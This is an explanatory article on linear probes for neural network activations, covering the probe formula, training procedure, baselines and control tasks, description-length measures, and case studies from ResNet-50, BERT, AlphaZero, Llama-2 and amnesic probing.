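# Linear probing: training simple classifiers on a neural network's activations to test what it represents

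## What a linear probe is and how to train one

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of an already trained neural network to predict some property of the input, such as the part of speech of a word, the state of a game board or whether a statement is true. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe does well on new inputs, a very simple rule is enough to recover the property from the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the method its name in work on image recognition, while language researchers were using much the same method under other names. Probes have since become a standard tool for studying language models, and some researchers now use them to monitor models for deception and misuse.

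### Activations and the probe formula

A neural network is a series of layers. In the simplest case, a layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and passes the result on. The result for a given input is the layer's activation, written h. A language model computes one activation vector at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). BERT-large, a text model Google released in 2018, has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 240 vectors, with no labels to explain what the numbers represent.

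For a property with D possible values, the probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix with one row per value and b is a list of D constants. Each row of W yields a score, namely its dot product with h plus the matching constant. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which turns them into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b, and nothing else, to minimise the cross-entropy: the average, over the training examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct value. For a yes-or-no property one vector w is enough, and the probe becomes ordinary logistic regression. The vector w is then a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far an activation lies along it. For a numerical property, researchers drop the softmax and fit Wh + b by least squares.

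The cross-entropy is a convex function of W and b, so it has no bad local minima, and a poor score can't be blamed on an unlucky training run. Alain and Bengio considered probes with several layers but decided against using them, partly because they lose this guarantee. When a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, which happens easily with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, the loss has no minimum because ever larger weights keep lowering it. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights fixes this.

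### The procedure

Training a probe starts with naming the property and collecting labelled inputs. The negative examples need to include near misses, or the probe may learn a different property. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for "is a politician". If every example is a person's name, the probe may detect anything political, because the negative examples include no other political content. If the negative examples are random words, the probe may only detect "is a person".

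Next the experimenter runs the inputs through the network and records the activations. Storing them on disk saves time, because fitting a probe takes many passes over the data. For one image network, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 examples per second when they ran the network each time, and about 6,000 when they read stored activations.

In a language model, the experimenter also has to choose which tokens' activations to use. For a property of a single word, the choice is obvious unless the model splits the word into several tokens, in which case the experimenter needs a rule, such as averaging their activations. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, a common choice is the average activation over all tokens. Averaging loses some precision. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe on averaged activations cannot distinguish a signal for "French" from one for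 "French noun".

One current recipe for fitting the probe, from *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), rescales every entry of the activation to mean zero and variance one, then fits a logistic regression with an L2 penalty (a cost proportional to the sum of the squared weights) of strength 10. Besides reducing overfitting, the penalty limits the weight on directions in which activations barely vary. A least-squares probe without a penalty gives each principal direction of the data a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance, so a slight correlation can give a low-variance direction a huge weight. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyses unpenalised probes in these terms and concludes that they favour directions that are unfaithful under intervention, meaning that edits along them do not change the network's output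 as the probe would suggest.

When a layer is very wide, the probe should also take only a subset of its activations as input. Some layers of the Inception v3 image network have hundreds of thousands of activations per picture, so Alain and Bengio trained each probe on those layers using a random 1,000 of them.

The experimenter scores the probe on held-out data, which was not used in training. Accuracy alone can hide a mismatch between the labelled property and the one the probe detects. Gurnee and colleagues therefore look at precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that get flagged). High recall with low precision suggests that the probe detects something broader than the label, while low recall with high precision suggests something narrower. Finally, the experimenter repeats the fit at every layer and plots score against depth. To report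 the best layer, the experimenter should pick it on a validation set and score it on separate test data, because the highest of 24 noisy layer scores will otherwise overestimate how well that layer does.

### Logistic regression or difference in means

Many recent studies skip the training and use the difference in means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. An example's score is the dot product of its activation with this vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that this calculation uses only the two class averages, whereas logistic regression uses every training example to find the best separation.

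The difference-in-means direction and the logistic regression direction can differ a good deal. Suppose the positive examples average one unit higher than the negative ones on both of two coordinates, with a variance of 1 on the first and 0.01 on the second. The difference in means is (1, 1). The best linear classifier for bell-shaped classes divides each difference by its variance, which gives (1, 100), because the second coordinate separates the classes much more reliably. In real models, how much the directions differ depends on the property. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between them, where 1 means identical, and found 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model for compassion. For honesty it was 0.94 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen, where the classes overlapped more and the logistic boundary rotated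 to separate them.

Logistic regression has an advantage over the difference in means when classes overlap, but its direction depends more on the particular sample. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split its data in half by topic, computed a direction from each half and compared them. For English text in one model, the agreement between halves was 0.858 for the difference in means and 0.516 for the probe weights. For Yoruba the figures were 0.105 and −0.016, so neither method gave a stable direction. The comparison used one fixed penalty and did not choose layers to suit the probe, which may have put logistic regression at a disadvantage. Unstable weights are acceptable when the probe is only used as a detector, but there is more reason to prefer the difference in means when researchers interpret the direction or edit activations along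 it to erase a property.

### Thermometers for an image network

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. They placed probes throughout ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and trained each one to predict the class. The probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

| Place in ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error, first to last block |
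|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 to 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 to 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 to 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 to 0.31 |

The error for the probe on the input makes the network look a little better than it is. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole image, so the probe on the input had only three numbers per photograph, while later probes had up to 2,048. But the error also falls steadily from 0.77 to 0.51 across blocks 8 to 13, which have equal width, so the number of inputs cannot explain that drop.

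They also probed a small, untrained network with random weights on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The probes' test error still fell from 8% to 2% through the layers, mostly at the first nonlinear step. A good probe score therefore doesn't prove that the network learned anything during training, which is why later studies add untrained networks and control tasks as baselines. They also used probes for debugging. A 128-layer network trained only after they added a shortcut around its first half, and the probes showed that this half then carried no useful signal.

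The falling error looks odd beside a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let X be the correct class, Y an early layer and Z a later one. The later layer has only the early layer to work from, so it cannot hold more information about the class. The raw pixels already contain everything that any layer will ever contain on the matter, and yet the probe on the pixels does worst.

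Alain and Bengio resolve the puzzle by comparing a photograph of a lion with the hexadecimal digits of its image file. The digits hold at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph. Similarly, a layer can lose information while making what remains easier to use. A linear probe measures how accessible a property is to a linear rule, so a low score does not show that the property is absent. Belinkov's (2021) survey, *Probing Classifiers*, reports the opposite advice from Pimentel and colleagues, who hold that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of what a representation contains. That advice is sound for estimating mutual information. By the inequality, though, the true mutual information can only stay level or fall with depth, so it would miss the change that the ResNet-50 probes detected.

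### Probes in language research

Belinkov traces probing in language research to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. Both trained classifiers on word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, to see which grammatical and semantic properties the vectors captured. Adi and colleagues soon did the same with vectors for whole sentences, testing for simple properties such as length.

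*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) used probes to choose between two accounts of how a network computes. Hupkes and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which takes in one symbol at a time, to solve bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). A recursive strategy would finish each bracket separately and store partial results, so after the 3 it should hold −1, the value of the inner bracket. A cumulative strategy would keep a running total of the whole expression and hold 6. They trained linear "diagnostic classifiers" on the network's activations to predict the values each strategy would hold at each step. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated with the cumulative values at 0.95 and with the recursive values at 0.52, so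 the network was doing something close to the cumulative strategy. The probes also showed where this account fails. The fit was poor for expressions that nest to the right, and the predicted values changed smoothly where the strategy requires jumps.

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) puts eight linguistic tasks into one format, called edge probing. The probe takes the activations for one or two spans of text and labels the span or the relation between the two. Given "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", for example, it should label the second as the thing eaten. The tasks range from parts of speech to coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing). These probes are not linear, because a small two-layer network assigns the labels.

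Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, then used the eight tasks to study the layers of BERT. For each task, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Engineers used to arrange separate language-processing programs in the same order. The order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the early probes label Toronto as a place. Once the probes for semantic roles identify Toronto as the thing smoked, the label changes to an organisation, the sports team.

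### The structural probe

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested directly whether a network represents the whole grammatical structure of a sentence, which labels on single words or pairs of words do not show. Linguists draw this structure as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "store" is next to "was", but "chef" is closer to "was" in the tree.

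The probe is a matrix B that maps activations into a new space, where the squared distance between words i and j is

d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training adjusts B so that these squared distances match the tree distances for all pairs of words in a set of parsed sentences. To predict the tree for a new sentence, the experimenter computes all the distances and connects the words by the shortest possible set of links.

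On BERT-large, 82.5% of the links in the predicted trees were correct. Linking each word to its neighbour scored 48.9%, and word vectors with no information about context scored 26.8%. The strongest baseline, a layer with random weights on top of those word vectors, scored 59.8%, about 23 points below BERT-large. A map into 64 or 128 dimensions did as well as larger ones, so the syntax occupies a small part of the 1,024-dimensional space.

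Hewitt and Manning grant that a deep network would almost certainly parse better as a probe. They deliberately chose a strict hypothesis so that a success would show something definite about the geometry. The distances omit some information, such as the type and direction of each grammatical relation, as *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) got better results with a non-linear version in all six languages it tested, so a linear map seems unable to capture part of the syntax.

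### Why linear probes often succeed

A flat boundary often separates nouns from verbs in a network's activations, although nothing in the definition of a neural network guarantees this. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode many properties as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where each cᵢ is the vector for one concept present in the input. Early evidence came from word embeddings, in which the vector from "women" to "men" is roughly the vector from "queen" to "king". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists the success of linear probes as further evidence, but using probes alone to support the hypothesis would be circular, because the hypothesis is also used to explain their success.

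The architecture gives a separate reason to expect linear representations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from that total. Gurnee and colleagues describe how the part of each layer that holds most of the parameters rescales the stream, multiplies it by a weight matrix and only then applies a nonlinear function. Each neuron therefore starts by taking the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector, as a linear probe does. A property that lies along a direction is available to every later neuron in one step, while a property encoded nonlinearly would need extra layers to decode. The network's output is also a softmax over a linear map, so training directly pushes the last layer towards linear separability. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey,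 cites theoretical work arguing that next-word prediction and the tendencies of gradient descent together push models towards linear representations.

A successful probe supports some versions of the linear representation hypothesis more than others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they count as the same. For example, if we stretch activation space along one axis, an unpenalised probe can shrink the weight on that axis and score as before, but the angles between directions change. Probe accuracy is therefore evidence that a direction exists, but not evidence about the angle between two directions.

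### Sparse probing

An ordinary probe can put weight on every entry of the activation, so it shows which layer carries a property but not which neurons. Gurnee and colleagues limited the probe to k neurons, setting all other weights to zero, and varied k from 256 down to 1. To choose the neurons, they kept those whose mean activation differed most between the classes, fitted a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and fitted again. For small k, they could also compute the provably best set. They tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

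In the middle layers, a single neuron was often enough to identify a property. One neuron was active on French text and almost nowhere else. Switching off such a neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest. In the early layers, many neurons separated a phrase such as "social security" almost perfectly from the test phrases, but on a wider body of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons picked out "social security" cleanly. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a case of superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over several neurons.

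*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenged that picture. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and grants that the share depends on how many weak activations one counts. Much of the disagreement depends on that choice, because a neuron that seems to have one job at its strongest activations can seem to have several at weaker ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

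A neuron with a single function can still be one of many that contribute to a task. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. As models in the Gemma 3 family grew, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. Labelled data still helps with detection. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), single neurons picked without labels detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers.

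## Checking that the score reflects the network and not the probe

Belinkov considers a probe that labels 87.8% of its test examples correctly, and points out that we can't call this accuracy high or low without something to compare it with.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), Li, Cotterell and Sachan trained logistic regression probes on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The probe for named entities (is "Disney" a person, an organisation or a place?) reached 87.8%, and the probe for coreference reached 81.2%. These scores are close, but a program that ignored the text and always gave the most common answer would score only 15.9% on named entities and 78.3% on coreference.

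| Task | Chance | Most common answer | Probe on GPT-2 with random weights | Probe on trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 2.1% | 12.6% | 38.8% | 89.6% |
| Named entity | 5.6% | 15.9% | 29.8% | 87.8% |
| Semantic role | 1.5% | 33.4% | 48.0% | 77.4% |
| Coreference | 50.0% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.2% |

### Baselines and upper bounds

The simplest baseline is to always predict the most common label. The next one to run is a probe on the raw input, which shows how much of the score can be achieved without the network. In language research this usually means a probe on fixed word vectors, and for safety probes it can mean one on simple word counts.

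Probing an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score comes from the architecture alone. This baseline can be strong. In Section 1, probes on an untrained digit network reached 2% error. The baseline also depends on which weights the experimenter resets. When Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, the part-of-speech probe fell to 38.8%. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained word vectors of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and put an untrained layer on top. A linear probe on that layer still tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's trained first layer.

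Comparing a probe's score with an upper bound shows how much the score could improve. Belinkov lists human performance, the best published result and a dedicated model trained on the task without frozen activations as possible upper bounds. A probe that scores 87.8% has recovered nearly everything known to be recoverable if the dedicated model scores 88%, but has missed a good deal if that model scores 99%.

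### Control tasks

None of these baselines shows how much of the task the probe learned by itself. With enough weights, a probe can identify each word from its activation and memorise the tag that usually goes with it, even if the network represents nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this ability. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure is:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
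2. Give each word one of the 45 tags at random, drawing each tag as often as it occurs in the real data.
3. Label every occurrence of the word with its random tag, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, and score it on held-out sentences.

The random tags follow no grammatical rule, so the probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. It can do no better than chance on words that aren't in the training data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

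| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On layer 1 of ELMo, adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task, to 97.3%, but by 21.6 points on the random task, from 71.2% to 92.8%. The larger probe's accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe could have achieved most of it by memorising. The linear probe also memorises, but much less, as its lower accuracy on the random task shows.

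Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it didn't help here. The selectivity of the one-hidden-layer probe went from 4.5 to 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised it to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Accuracy also matters, however. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on, the most accurate probe was nonlinear even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned every probe for selectivity (92.8% against 91.0%). They accept a nonlinear probe in such cases, because simpler probes seem unable to extract some of the syntax.

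Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's layer 1 beats layer 2 by 0.6 points in accuracy, and layer 2 is barely more accurate than an untrained layer. But layer 2's selectivity is 5.4 points higher than layer 1's and 10.8 points higher than the untrained layer's. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify the word more easily from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors, and uses the word's identity as a clue to its part-of-speech tag. The 0.6-point difference is therefore poor evidence that layer 1 represents parts of speech better, though the selectivity scores don't prove that layer 2 does.

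The control score also has a weakness, because it depends on the activations as well as the probe. Li and colleagues found that the same logistic regression probe scored 48.8% on a control task with trained GPT-2 and 35.8% with the randomly reset copy. They also tested a method with no separate classifier, training a prefix of artificial tokens that makes GPT-2 output the label itself. On the reset copy this method hardly beat the most common answer (13.1% against 12.6%), so it seemed to learn almost nothing on its own. Yet it scored 74.5% on the control task with trained GPT-2, which made it the least selective of the three methods they compared. An experimenter who tested only the reset copy would have judged it the best.

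### The dispute over probe complexity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that an experimenter should hold the probe back. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the property T and the activation h:

I(T; h) = H(T) − H(T | h)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can compute H(T | h) directly, but the cross-entropy of any probe is at least as large. H(T) minus the cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound. On this view, a probe can learn the task only from activations that carry the information, so it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the property or the probe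 "just learned the task".

They also object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The best possible solution to such a task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that memorise badly. They point out that memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Their alternative is a control function c, which keeps the labels but replaces each activation with something simpler, such as a fixed vector for the word without its context. The gain, I(T; h) − I(T; c(h)), measures what the context added. They estimated it for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. For parts of speech, the gain over fixed word vectors was positive in only five languages. For the type of grammatical relation between two words, it was positive in all eleven, but was at most 12% of the total uncertainty.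 In theory the gain can't be negative, so the six negative estimates for parts of speech show how far real probes, trained on limited data, fall short of the ideal.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that BERT's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself, because two different sentences will almost never produce the same vectors. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about the language and nothing about BERT. They concede that researchers who prefer simple probes are instead trying to measure how easily a property can be extracted, and they call for a rigorous definition of that ease.

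Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. They write the probe's cross-entropy as

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; h) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. One probe can thus have a lower loss than another because its activations carry more information or because it fits better. Control tasks and control functions both subtract a control loss to cancel the KL term, and Zhu and Rudzicz show that the errors left over are nearly the same.

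Their experiments support this less well than their algebra does. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because the correlations are just as low between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion. The algebra also assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the word determines the label, so any activation that identifies the word also carries information about the label. This would explain why control scores changed with the network in the GPT-2 experiments.

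### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure of how easily labels can be extracted from activations. The score is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

In the online version of the code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob knows nothing at first, so each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain after every block until Bob has all n labels:

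L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(y from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | the matching activations)

Here tᵢ is the number of labels sent after block i, and θᵢ is the weights of the probe trained on them. With 45 tags, each label in the first block takes about 5.5 bits. Once the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.99, a label takes about 0.015 bits. The total is therefore smaller for a probe that does well after few examples. If a simple rule links activations to labels, the probe learns it early and most of the labels take few bits to send. Random tags continue to take many bits because the probe has to memorise another tag for each new word.

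Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers. ELMo's layer 0 contains the word vectors before the model adds any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Code length, real task | Code length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
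| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but encoding the random tags took almost twice as many bits. Accuracy at this layer was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length also varied less across random seeds. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 had higher accuracy depended on the seed, but layer 1 always had the shorter code.

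Layer 1 is therefore best by code length, and layer 2 by selectivity. Code length measures how quickly a probe can learn the tags from a layer, using any clues in the layer, while selectivity discounts what the probe could have achieved by recognising words. Researchers who compare layers should state which of the two they mean.

Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and the two codes gave consistent results. The online code is easier to run because it only requires training an ordinary probe on growing subsets of the data. Both remain in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them as the two standard methods.

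### Controls for properties of more than one word

Belinkov argues in the survey that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is unclear how to build one for whole sentences, because the same sentence hardly ever occurs twice. For sentences, Belinkov recommends a control dataset, in which every example has the same value of the property. Representing the property doesn't help a network trained on this data do its task, so a probe that still finds the property gives a baseline. This method requires training another network, which is rarely practical for a large language model.

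In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted control tasks to a property unrelated to word types. They had two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, solve problems step by step. They then copied the activation at each step's tokens, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if that run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes predicted the label on held-out questions with an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen over 25 tasks. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

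Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so an obvious shortcut for a probe is to detect how far along a token is and predict the usual success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the result. This kept the success rate at each position but removed any other link between the activations and their labels. The control probes reached only 0.552 for Llama and 0.532 for Qwen, which leaves selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263.

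This largely answers Belinkov's objection. The method doesn't require word types, only that the experimenter name a shortcut, keep it intact and randomise everything else. But the control only covers the shortcut the experimenter thought of. Each question contributes one activation per position, so activations at the same position all come from different questions. A probe that recognised easy questions would therefore also pass this test.

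### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) uses these methods together in a large study. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The study tests whether its network nevertheless represents the concepts that human players use.

The researchers defined a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for features such as king safety, mobility and threats. The researchers wrote another 116, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. They took positions from an archive of human games and removed duplicates. For each numerical concept, they trained the probe on 100,000 positions and used 30,000 each for validation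 and testing.

Each of the network's 20 layers has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, so an unregularized probe could easily overfit. To reduce this risk, the researchers fitted a linear regression with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and drives most weights to exactly zero. They measured success by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. They repeated this for every concept and every layer at many points during the network's million training steps.

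"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" reports two controls. A probe on the raw board showed which concepts can be computed easily without the network, such as the number of pieces. A probe for random numbers checked that the method could not fit arbitrary targets. This second control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, because no position occurs twice and so memorising random numbers doesn't help on the test set. Comparing training steps is more convincing, because the architecture, positions and fitting procedure stay the same, so a rise in r² has to come from what AlphaZero learned.

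Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of a position, was hardly predictable before step 16,000. From step 64,000 onwards, r² exceeded 0.75 after 10 layers. Many other concepts started becoming easier to predict around step 32,000, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results. Some concepts, including threats, were easiest to predict in early layers and much harder in later ones, perhaps because later layers use and then discard them, or encode them nonlinearly.

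Low scores are harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues could never predict several pawn concepts, but they suspect the L1 penalty caused this, since a concept spread over many squares needs many weights. Poorly chosen labels can also lower the score. In Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, they at first hid a linear representation of the board.

A good probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe trained on AlphaZero's network was furthest off in predicting Stockfish's total score. In all 12 cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore captures in progress because its search plays them out, but AlphaZero's network has to anticipate some of them. The probe's errors apparently reflected this difference between the two programs.

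McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Testing on held-out positions can't rule out that the network represents something that only correlates with the human concept in ordinary games.

### Maps of places and dates

A probe can also supply structure that the network lacks. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of open language models, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. On held-out places, the probe for the largest model reached an r² of 0.911. A nonlinear probe reached 0.926, so the linear probe recovered nearly all the accessible information. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died (r² of 0.835) but did poorly on locations within New York City (r² of 0.359).

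The predictions form a recognisable world map, but the map could come from either the model or the probe. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could give the direction for France a weight equal to France's latitude, do the same for every other country, and place each city near the middle of its country. The probe would then have learned the map from its training labels, even though the model represents nothing about geography beyond which country each place is in.

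Testing on ordinary held-out places can't reveal this, because the training data includes other places in the same country. So Gurnee and Tegmark left out one whole country at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predictions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did. An error of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out of the probe's training data. It rose only from 0.115 to 0.119 when they left out a whole century of historical figures, but from 0.262 to 0.433, close to random, when they left out a borough of New York.

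The error for unseen countries is well below 0.5, which a bare list of countries would not explain. The probe tended to put an unseen country in the right direction relative to others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They add that the model might instead represent membership in a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders. Training without one country would then still give the probe some of the information it needs to place that country.

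## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

A language model could contain an accurate map of the world that has no effect on anything it writes. No probe score can rule this out, so researchers intervene by changing an activation while the network runs and checking whether the output changes. They can erase a property from the activations to see whether the network does worse without it, or add a direction to see whether the output shifts accordingly.

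### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if BERT uses a grammatical property to predict words, erasing the property should make its predictions worse. They tested six properties on the last layer of BERT-base, whose activations have 768 numbers. To erase a property, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
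2. Remove from every activation its component along each direction the classifier uses. For a single direction w, this replaces h with h − w(w·h)/(w·w).
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until its accuracy is within one point of always giving the most common label.

They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word. An edit this large could do damage no matter what it removes, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

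| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Phrase start | 85.1% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
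| Phrase end | 83.1% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% |

Without any edit, word accuracy was 94.12% on the data for the first three properties and 94.00% on the data for the others. Erasing fine part-of-speech tags reduced word accuracy far more than removing random directions did. Probes found phrase starts with 85% accuracy, yet erasing that information did not reduce word accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the loss in word accuracy after erasure (rank correlation 0.09).

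In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the earlier drop. They call this measure selectivity, but it differs from Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. Accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 74%, so erasing those labels had removed other information too.

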